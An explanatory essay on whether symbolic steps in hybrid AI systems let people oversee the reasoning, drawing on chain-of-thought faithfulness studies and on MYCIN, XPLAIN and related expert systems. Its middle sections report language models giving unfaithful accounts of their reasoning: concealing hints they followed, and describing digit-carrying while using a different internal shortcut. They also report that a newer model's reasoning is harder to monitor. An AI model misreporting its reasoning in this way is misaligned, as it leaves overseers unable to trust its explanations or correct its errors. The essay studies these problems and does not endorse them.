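# Do symbolic intermediate representations give real oversight of hybrid AI reasoning?

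## What symbolic steps are and what oversight asks of them

A symbolic intermediate representation is an explicit, structured record that an AI system produces between its input and its answer. The record may consist of rules, named concepts, a path through a store of facts, a checklist, a logical formula or a proof. Each item in it is a "symbolic step". Engineers have built systems around such records since the 1970s, partly for accuracy and partly because people can read the steps and, in principle, check them.

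Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks a system how to treat a patient who has a fever and a cough. The system recommends amoxicillin, a common antibiotic of the penicillin family, and displays three steps:

1. The X-ray shows consolidation (fluid in the lung tissue).
2. Consolidation together with fever and cough indicates bacterial pneumonia.
3. Bacterial pneumonia, in a patient with no recorded penicillin allergy, calls for amoxicillin.

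Nothing here looks wrong, but before relying on the recommendation, the doctor would want to know what the image-reading network was responding to when it produced the word "consolidation". It could have been the lung, or a mark left by the portable scanners that hospitals use for their sickest patients. The system may have settled on amoxicillin before any rule ran, because the referral letter already mentioned it. The patient's age may also have counted, although it appears in no step. If the doctor knows of an allergy missing from the file, they would also want to know whether correcting step 3 would change the recommendation. Oversight here means a person's ability to find out why a system gave an answer, catch errors and make corrections that take effect.

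### Hybrid systems and their symbols

The imagined system is a hybrid, meaning that it joins a learned neural network to explicit symbols or to a program that works on them. Researchers usually call this "neurosymbolic" AI. Here the network turns pixels into a word and a small program applies rules to the word, but other hybrids divide the work differently. For example, a language model may translate a question into logic and pass it to a solver, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows.

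The symbols themselves come in a handful of forms:

- A rule has the form "if these findings hold, conclude this".
- A named concept is a value under a human label, such as "consolidation: present".
- A graph path is a chain of facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (amoxicillin, treats, pneumonia).
- A checklist or rubric is a fixed set of items that the system marks or scores one by one.
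- A formula or query is the question rewritten in logic or code.
- A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a permitted inference.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe limits on what such records can explain. Some systems use logical rules only during training, to penalize bad outputs, so a user has no symbolic reasoning to inspect when the system answers. Where the rules stay explicit, a user can trace which symbols led to which prediction and correct them. That trace accurately describes the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. For the pneumonia patient, the three steps may fully explain how the system got from "consolidation" to amoxicillin without explaining how it got from the X-ray to "consolidation".

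### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader without describing how the answer was reached. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning behind the answer.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems with a second component trained to write explanations from examples written by people. The component learns to produce the kind of text people write, but nothing in its training ties that text to the decision it accompanies. They worry most about settings like a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.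 A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a tool supposedly highlights the words that mattered to a model, but it actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model decided.

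Developers often describe systems with readable internals as "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg say this claim needs testing by the same methods as any explanation added afterwards. They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

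### Agreement, dependence and intervention

The three steps lead to amoxicillin, and the system recommends amoxicillin, but this agreement is weak evidence that the steps produced the recommendation. In a causal chain, *x* → *T* → *A*, the system derives the steps (*T*) from the input (*x*) and the answer (*A*) from the steps. With a common cause, *T* ← *x* → *A*, the input produces the steps and the answer separately. The letter's mention of amoxicillin would push the system towards recommending that drug, and also towards steps that end in it. The doctor sees the same screen in both cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bao and colleagues applied this distinction to language models and found reasoning of the chain type generally more faithful. There are also mixtures, in which the input affects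 the answer both directly and through the steps.

An intervention can distinguish these structures. Someone changes a symbolic step, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. For example, they might change "no recorded penicillin allergy" to "penicillin allergy". In a chain, the system should now recommend a different drug. If the letter was the common cause, the system will still recommend amoxicillin. The answer has to change in the right way, because one that changes arbitrarily after any edit is sensitive to the steps without following them.

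Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes in ordinary language before its answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for instance), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If they had asked for the answer in a fresh turn instead, the model could have worked it out again from the question. From the altered step, the model could continue correctly as if nothing had changed, point out the error and correct it, or follow the error to a wrong answer.

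With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to how difficult the task is for the model, but the kind of edit probably matters more than they suggest. On multistep arithmetic from the harder set, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading sentences did so less than a quarter of the time.

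Recovering from a planted error helps accuracy but is less good for oversight, because a doctor's true correction could be lost in the same way as an experimenter's false one. The experiment is also limited because it used small models and tested only whether the written steps constrain the answer, not whether they describe the computation inside the network.

Editing has a further drawback, which is that the model must continue from a line it would never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by resampling. They let a model continue many times from just before a step, and many times from just after it, and compare how often it arrives at its original answer. The difference is the step's "advantage":

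*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching that answer from the text so far, *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability after adding step *a*. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on the probability, but the second, about the coordinates of a single point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, and the models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what the measurements would permit. A step with no measured effect is not necessarily a sham, because the answer may already have been close to certain.

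### Why free-text reasoning makes symbols attractive

The main reason to use symbols is that free-text reasoning is often unfaithful, even though chain-of-thought seems to offer readable steps without rules or solvers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper notes other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

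Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and adds cases where the reasoning text omits important parts of the decision. People still rely on the text. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and found that 217 of them made a central claim that relied on the text as an account of the model's reasoning. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

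There is evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next one. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient, perhaps one who differs only in age, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

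(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the score ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did carry information about behaviour. It is less clear how much of that information reflects a model's access to its own workings. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, the score fell by only about two to four percentage points. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

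The readable text may also be becoming a less reliable source of warnings. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

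Symbolic steps could avoid part of this problem. Wang and colleagues describe methods in which a language model translates a question into code and an ordinary program computes the answer. The program's result then depends on the code by construction. The model still does the translation, so the earlier doubts apply to that step.

### Five questions

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning text: each step must make a difference, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. With symbols, it also matters whether their names are accurate, and oversight depends on the person who has to use them. The five questions below cover all of this and apply equally to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, and to a machine-checked proof.

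1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* The pneumonia rules are only as good as the network's use of "consolidation". Marra and colleagues regard shared meaning between the network and the human-written rules as fundamental to any useful guarantee. Without it, a system can provably satisfy its formal specification and still not do what its designers intended.

2. *Does the answer depend on them?* If a program computes the answer from the symbols and nothing else, it does. If a network can also see the original input, someone has to intervene and find out.

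3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* Barez and colleagues recount what researchers found when they traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school, and left out the lookup. A record need not list every internal detail, but it does need the critical ones. For the pneumonia patient, those could include the letter or the patient's age.

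4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* Davies and Bearman treat readability as a condition separate from faithfulness, and propose that developers score it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Acting on a step asks for more than reading it: the doctor must be able to recognise the mistake, change it and have the system use the change. A proof can be correct in every line and too long for anyone to read.

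5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* Dependence is a matter of cause, and this is a matter of logic. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It miscalculates the third side as 16, then adds 13, the correct length, without remark. The answer of 30 cm is right, but the steps as first written lead to 33. In a hybrid system the gap can also open at the very end, when a language model rewords the program's result for the user. The rules may yield "amoxicillin", and the doctor may read "amoxicillin for two weeks".

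## MYCIN's rule traces: an accurate record that explained little

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. Researchers at Stanford University developed this expert system in the 1970s, working with physicians to turn specialist knowledge into several hundred if-then rules. MYCIN had no neural network, so it was not a hybrid system, but it makes a good first case because people wrote all its rules and it recorded the ones it applied.

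### Rules, goals and certainty factors

A doctor used MYCIN by answering questions at a terminal. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a sample consultation in which the program asks some fifty questions about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. It then lists four organisms that might be responsible and recommends gentamicin, an antibiotic that covers all four.

MYCIN stored each fact as a triple of an object, an attribute and a value, for instance that the site of culture 2 is the throat. Every triple carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The rules, which eventually numbered about 500, derived new facts from old ones. One of them, put into ordinary language, is:

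> If the organism is gram-negative (a staining test result), rod-shaped and unable to grow in oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The conclusion gets the full 0.6 only if all three conditions are certain. Otherwise the program lowers the conclusion's certainty according to the least certain condition. Several rules can also support the same conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show a consultation in which the doctor entered *E. coli* as a possibility with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the figure to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

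MYCIN chose its questions by backward chaining, which means working from a goal back to the facts needed to reach it. If the goal was to identify an organism, the program went through these steps:

1. It retrieved every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity.
2. It took one of these rules and checked the conditions in order.
3. When it came to a condition it had no information on, it made that condition a new goal and started again from step 1.
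4. If no rule could supply the information, it asked the doctor. If the doctor didn't know either, it skipped the rule.

### How WHY and HOW worked

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on MYCIN, added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. The team realised that showing doctors the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking them. Randall Davis, another member of the project, then turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

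Both commands used a tree that recorded the consultation. Each node stored a goal, any question the program had asked, the rules it had tried and why any rule had failed. WHY went up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and HOW went down from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

Scott and colleagues give an example in which MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium. After fourteen questions, it asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the information will help to determine the organism's category, and it displays rule 037 with the settled conditions separated from the open one:

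- Already established: the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen.
- Still open: the patient caught the infection outside hospital.
- Conclusion if this is true: strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The doctor types WHY again. This time the program replies that it needs the category in order to find the organism's identity, and displays rule 003, which compares the organism with the members of its category. Two commands have therefore shown the whole line of reasoning above the question:

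hospital-acquired? → (rule 037) → category → (rule 003) → identity

The doctor can also question the facts that MYCIN treats as settled. If the doctor asks how it established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8. If the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered. This branch of the reasoning ends in the doctor's own observation, unlike the pneumonia example, where a network supplied the word "consolidation" and nobody could see how.

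Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had rejected a possibility. In one session, a user asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*. MYCIN replied that only rule 033 could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus*, and that it had never tried the rule because the rule required a round organism and this one was a rod.

### Why the trace was faithful

Each MYCIN rule was LISP code that the computer executed. To display a rule, the program translated that same code into English using fixed templates, so the doctor saw the rule that had run or was about to run. In the systems that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about, by contrast, a separate component learns to write convincing explanations.

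The guarantee was weaker for questions about why a rule had not run. Scott and colleagues explain that the program could read its rules but not the code of the interpreter, which chose the next rule to try. Programmers had built their own knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines, so an answer like the one about *Streptococcus* was accurate only if they had described the interpreter correctly.

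### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, found out how little the traces explained when he tried to teach with them. His program GUIDON, which he describes in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, gave medical students a case and let them act as the consultant. It compared their requests for information with MYCIN's questions, and their hypotheses with MYCIN's conclusions. The team expected students to be able to learn from the rules because they came from experts and MYCIN could already display them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, Clancey reports the team's surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

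His main example is a rule about tetracycline, an antibiotic: if the patient is under 8 years old, do not prescribe it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that the rule had puzzled him since his first months on the project. He understood all the words but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing reasons run as follows:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
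2. The drug builds up in the growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not prescribe the drug.

The rule goes straight from the child's age to the advice. However often a student typed WHY, the program could only move on to another rule or goal, because nobody had entered the reasons connecting the age to the advice. Those reasons justify the rule, which is different from showing that the program applied it.

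Clancey doubts that the experts had consciously left anything out. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. The reasons behind a rule are the same for every patient, so a doctor doesn't need to repeat them each time. A trace that omits them can therefore be faithful to the program, and fairly close to the expert's habits, without helping a student understand the rules.

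The justification matters most when someone has to decide whether to break the rule. Clancey imagines a child with an infection that could be fatal. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline is meant to prevent stained teeth may prescribe the drug anyway, but a doctor who has seen only the rule cannot tell whether the drug might kill the child or just stain the child's teeth.

Clancey argues that adding the missing steps as further rules would often make diagnosis worse, because doctors cannot observe many of the steps in an infection. They usually work out how an organism entered the body after making the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish the route first would get stuck. He kept the justifications separate instead. A small demonstration program restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as stages in the course of an infection. For the rule linking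 alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and lowers the patient's resistance.

A justification can also be plausible but wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, though Clancey notes that it still helps students remember the rule.

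### Strategy in the order of clauses

The alcoholism rule, number 535, has five conditions:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. The evidence about its cause is only circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, the rule gives some support to *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). Their order makes no logical difference, but it determined what MYCIN did, because the interpreter checked them from first to last. Since the age condition came before the alcoholism condition, MYCIN never used this rule to ask whether a child was an alcoholic. Being over 17 is not evidence for either bacterium. Somebody had included the age condition to prevent a silly question, assuming that children are not alcoholics.

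The opening clauses had another purpose, which was to make the program establish that the patient had meningitis, and then that it was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible diagnostic strategy that a student should learn. But these clauses were written in the same notation as the clause on alcoholism, which was the only real evidence in the rule. A student who typed WHY would have seen the age and the type of meningitis in one list of established facts, with nothing to indicate why either was there.

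Some of the order in a trace was arbitrary. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when the team had entered them. A student therefore could not tell from the trace whether one question came before another by deliberate strategy or only because of the rule numbers.

### Structure and the NEOMYCIN redesign

Clancey found that the rules lacked structure as well as justification and strategy. By structure he means the categories and relations that organise medical knowledge. One MYCIN rule leads from a low white blood cell count to three likely bacteria, and another leads from steroid treatment to the same three. A physician sees at once that a low count and steroids are both linked to a weakened immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN could not represent that connection. It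 had no entry for leukopenia, the medical term for a low white cell count, and its knowledge base did not state explicitly that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. It kept hierarchies of diseases and of patient findings, and it expressed strategy in general rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". For bacterial meningitis, the program would look up the causes labelled unusual and investigate each. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, by Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, describes how separating strategy from medical facts let NEOMYCIN explain its strategy as well as its rules. XPLAIN, a system by William Swartout, addressed the missing justifications.

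In a postscript to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), an earlier version of the 1983 paper, Clancey suggests that MYCIN's simple, uniform rule format may have been important to the program's success. The format let the team build and test the system quickly, at a time when researchers understood little about how experts reason.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Clancey originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, he called it a "design rationale", an interpretation of why people had written the rule as they did. People can produce any number of reasons for or against the same rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it. He thought the most useful rationale records what was wrong with the previous version when people tried to use it.

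Clancey gives the age limit in the tetracycline rule as 8 in his 1983 paper and as 7 in his 1993 paper. The chain of reasons about bones and teeth fits both limits equally well, so it explains why there is an age limit without showing that either number is right.

He also questioned whether making a rule's hidden assumptions explicit gives the program any more understanding. The team could have replaced the age clause with a separate rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic, but MYCIN would not have understood alcoholism either way. The separate rule would mainly have helped the people who read and maintained the program.

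Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and justification was sound, but he would have changed the teaching. Before building GUIDON, he would have given students MYCIN, challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed, and asked them to explain why.

### The five questions applied to MYCIN

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* Mostly, because people chose the names and doctors supplied the observations. Some meanings shifted as the rules multiplied, however. Clancey found that "significance", a term MYCIN applied to organisms, had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in the culture. Certainty factors were ambiguous as well. In rules about causes, they combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment, so a doctor could not read 0.4 simply as a degree of belief.

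2. *Does the answer depend on them?* It does, by construction. If the doctor in the hospital example had reported a gram-positive organism, rule 037 would have failed and its conclusion would have disappeared. Researchers could read this from the code, without an experiment.

3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* The trace covered the rules and facts behind a diagnosis, but the strategy hidden in the order of clauses affected every consultation and never appeared as strategy. There was also a gap at the point of treatment. The team had first written the procedure for choosing drugs as ordinary LISP code, outside the rules, where the explanation routines could not reach it. Clancey later worked on moving it into rules. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, accordingly describe MYCIN's responses as accurate about "a portion of its reasoning".

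4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* A doctor could read a single rule easily, but had to request every rule in turn to follow a whole line of reasoning. WHY could combine several rules into one explanation if the user typed a number for the level of detail, and Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used this option. Correcting a rule was harder than reading it. Normally an expert stated the change in English and a programmer converted it into LISP. Clancey found that people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying the rules, and even the NEOMYCIN team needed many hours with those authors to work out what the clauses were for. One rule consisted of a table of certainty factors for different protein levels in the spinal fluid. An expert summarised it in a sentence: low protein suggests a virus, and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis.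 A physician who had only the table would not have known which numbers they could safely change.

5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* Yes. The program that drew the conclusions also printed them, with fixed wording, so no language model could add "for two weeks" on the way to the doctor. But an answer that follows from the rules is only as good as the rules. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that patients normally encountered by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them, and a human expert could work that out from knowing how the disease spreads, which MYCIN's rules did not contain.

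## XPLAIN and its successors: recording why a rule exists

MYCIN could show a doctor the tetracycline rule but not the reason for it. William Swartout argued that any program that explains itself by translating its own code will have this gap. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares such a program to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. Similarly, programmers use medical knowledge to write a program but leave that knowledge out of the code because the program runs correctly without it, so tracing the code cannot recover it.

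Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program from stated medical facts and record how it did so. He called the system XPLAIN.

### The Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Swartout tried out the idea on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that helped doctors set doses of digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. The toxic dose is not much higher than the useful one, and patients differ in how much they can tolerate.

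One danger is that digitalis increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers working at once can set off ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. High calcium or low potassium in the blood also increases automaticity, so the Advisor lowered the dose for patients with either condition.

The original Advisor produced explanations much as MYCIN did. If a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. The doctor learned where the question came in the program, but not what calcium had to do with digitalis.

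A longer trace could be worse. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. Only the 0.67 affected the dose. The other steps were internal record keeping, and Swartout thought they would confuse a physician.

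In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the Advisor and put their questions to him aloud. One of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The Advisor could not have given that answer unless its programmers had stored it as fixed text. Someone might later change the code without updating the text, and the explanation would no longer match the program.

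### How XPLAIN writes a program

As Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, explains, the developer supplies two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds facts of the kind medical students learn in lectures, such as:

increased calcium → increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

increased digitalis → increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

These facts do not tell anyone what to do. That knowledge is in the domain principles, which are general methods. The principle for anticipating toxicity has three parts:

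- **Goal:** anticipate drug toxicity.
- **Domain rationale:** look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which a higher level of the drug also causes.
- **Prototype method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

The principle mentions neither calcium nor digitalis. XPLAIN's automatic programmer, the Writer, combines it with the facts:

1. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
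2. It finds the principle whose goal matches.
3. It searches the domain model for the pattern in the rationale. High calcium fits, and so does low potassium.
4. It makes a copy of the method for each match and fills in the blanks, which gives "if calcium is increased, reduce the dose of digitalis".
5. It treats each new instruction as a goal and continues until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication.

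The Writer keeps the resulting tree of goals, together with the matches that produced each branch. Swartout calls this record the refinement structure.

When a patient has both high calcium and low potassium, the Writer must determine whether to reduce the dose twice. It first checks the domain model to confirm that neither condition causes the other, since the program would otherwise count one problem twice. It also checks that the combined effect is at least the sum of the two separate effects. Finally, it requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

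### Lowering a dose for high calcium

Suppose the rebuilt Advisor asks for a patient's calcium level and the doctor types "why?". XPLAIN assembles its reply from three places in the record:

- From the goal above the question, it reports that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity.
- From the matched rationale, it reports that increased calcium causes increased automaticity, as increased digitalis does.
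- From the completed method, it reports that the system will reduce the dose if calcium is high.

The original Advisor could report only its goals. In one of Swartout's examples, the calcium level is 13 and the threshold is 11, so the program multiplies the dose by 0.8:

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

XPLAIN produces the sentence about automaticity by translating the facts from which the Writer generated the calcium check. A programmer could have typed the same sentence by hand, but it would not have had this connection to the program. If a developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the pattern would no longer match and the check would disappear. The justification therefore accurately reflects how the program was produced, though the medical facts in it could still be wrong.

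The record does not justify the numbers. The domain model's links have no numerical weights, and XPLAIN asks the developer for constants when it needs them. The original Advisor used a calcium threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75, and the explanation about automaticity would fit those figures equally well. Clancey's justification of the tetracycline rule had the same weakness.

### The error about myxedema

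Rebuilding the Advisor exposed a medical error. The original program treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium, but the effect of myxedema did not add to the effects of the other sensitivities, as the Writer's checks required. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. The program should have changed its estimate of how fast the patient excretes digitalis.

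The old trace showed the factor of 0.67 accurately, but a doctor could not have told from it that the reason for the factor was mistaken. This is good evidence that writing down reasons helps people find errors. However, the developer found this error while building the system, not while reading its explanations.

### Trace, strategic and deep explanations

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, divides expert-system explanations into three kinds. He imagines a program that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made a car's engine die:

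- A **trace explanation** gives the reasoning steps: the user reported a spluttering engine, and a rule connects that symptom with the filter.
- A **strategic explanation** gives the plan: there are three engine subsystems to check, and the program began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there.
- A **deep explanation** gives the underlying cause: a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

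MYCIN offered traces, NEOMYCIN added strategic explanations, and XPLAIN added deep explanations. A trace needs only the rules the program already has, but someone has to supply further knowledge for the other two.

### Explainable Expert Systems and the cost of recording reasons

Swartout continued the work at the University of Southern California in a project called Explainable Expert Systems (EES), funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore write that they wanted a system to explain the reasons for its actions, its general strategies and the terms it used.

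In the project's final report, Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates the method with a prototype that suggested improvements to LISP programs. One suggestion was to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. In an ordinary expert system, this would be a single rule. EES derived it from more general knowledge:

1. The user wants a program that is easier to maintain.
2. A general plan directs the system to apply changes that improve the characteristic the user has chosen.
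3. The domain model defines a change that improves maintainability as one that replaces a construct with a more general one.
4. `setq` assigns values to simple variables, while `setf` also works for a broader class, so the replacement qualifies.

The system could then tell the user that `setf` was preferable because it was more general. If no plan matched a goal, EES could restate the goal in other terms or split it into parts, while XPLAIN could only split goals. EES recorded that step too.

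Paris acknowledges that some programmers would disagree that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain. This counts in favour of the approach, because a programmer who can see the reason for the advice can reject it on its merits.

Recording why a rule exists required additional knowledge. To justify replacing one command, the developers had to define programs, transformations, storage locations and two kinds of variable, and state how they were related. Paris calls capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design "a daunting task", and the project recorded only the parts most useful for explanation.

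Swartout had run into the same difficulty with XPLAIN. He first planned to write the development record by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. Most of the effort actually went into deciding how to represent the facts and principles, and getting the Writer to use them was relatively easy. He suspected that no explanation based on a real understanding of the program could be produced with much less effort.

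Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers of expert systems were slow to adopt frameworks like EES. The abstract knowledge seemed a burden to them, since the system could reach its conclusions without it. The work also required someone who knew both the subject and how to explain it, and such people are hard to find.

### Reconstructive explanation

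XPLAIN and EES drew their explanations from the same knowledge as the program. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, proposed separating explanation from reasoning. They thought existing explanations were little more than traces, which suited the engineers maintaining a system much better than its users. They also thought a good explanation might have to reorganise the system's actual line of reasoning.

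Their program, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. After the expert system reached a conclusion, Rex used its own store of knowledge to look for a chain, mostly of causes, leading from the patient's or machine's data to that conclusion. It then showed the user this chain, called the "line of explanation".

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the approach by comparing it with human experts. Experts often cannot remember every step they took to solve a problem. When asked to explain a solution, they combine the fragments they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good.

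He also argues that engineers could choose the most effective reasoning method even if users wouldn't understand it, because the explainer could substitute a simpler one. He suggests that explaining might even improve the reasoning, as when someone describes a problem to a colleague and notices something they had missed. A reconstructive explainer that tried to justify a rule learned from experience might find exceptions to it.

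This approach makes the explanation less faithful to the system's reasoning. Wick describes the task as finding "plausible connections" between observed elements of that reasoning. The explanation is partly tied to what happened because it uses those elements, but it may connect them in ways the system did not.

The myxedema error shows how this could mislead a doctor. If the original Digitalis Advisor lowered the dose for a patient with myxedema, a reconstructive explainer added to the program, with an up-to-date textbook, could explain that myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis, so the patient needs less of it. This is correct medicine, but the program had treated the disease as a sensitivity and had not adjusted its estimate of excretion. The doctor would have a convincing reason to trust a faulty program, and might assume that its later doses allowed for the slower excretion.

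If the doctor only wants to know whether a lower dose is reasonable, such an explanation is still valuable as an independent argument for it, perhaps more valuable than a trace. It is much less useful for finding out what the program did or predicting what it will do with the next patient.

Swartout had considered a more limited departure from the truth, which he called "white lies". The original Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage once potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version varied the cut according to how low the potassium was. He suggested that a system could explain the simple version first and then use recorded differences between the versions to show how the current one worked. A user could then get from the simplification to the accurate account, which a reconstructed explanation does not guarantee.

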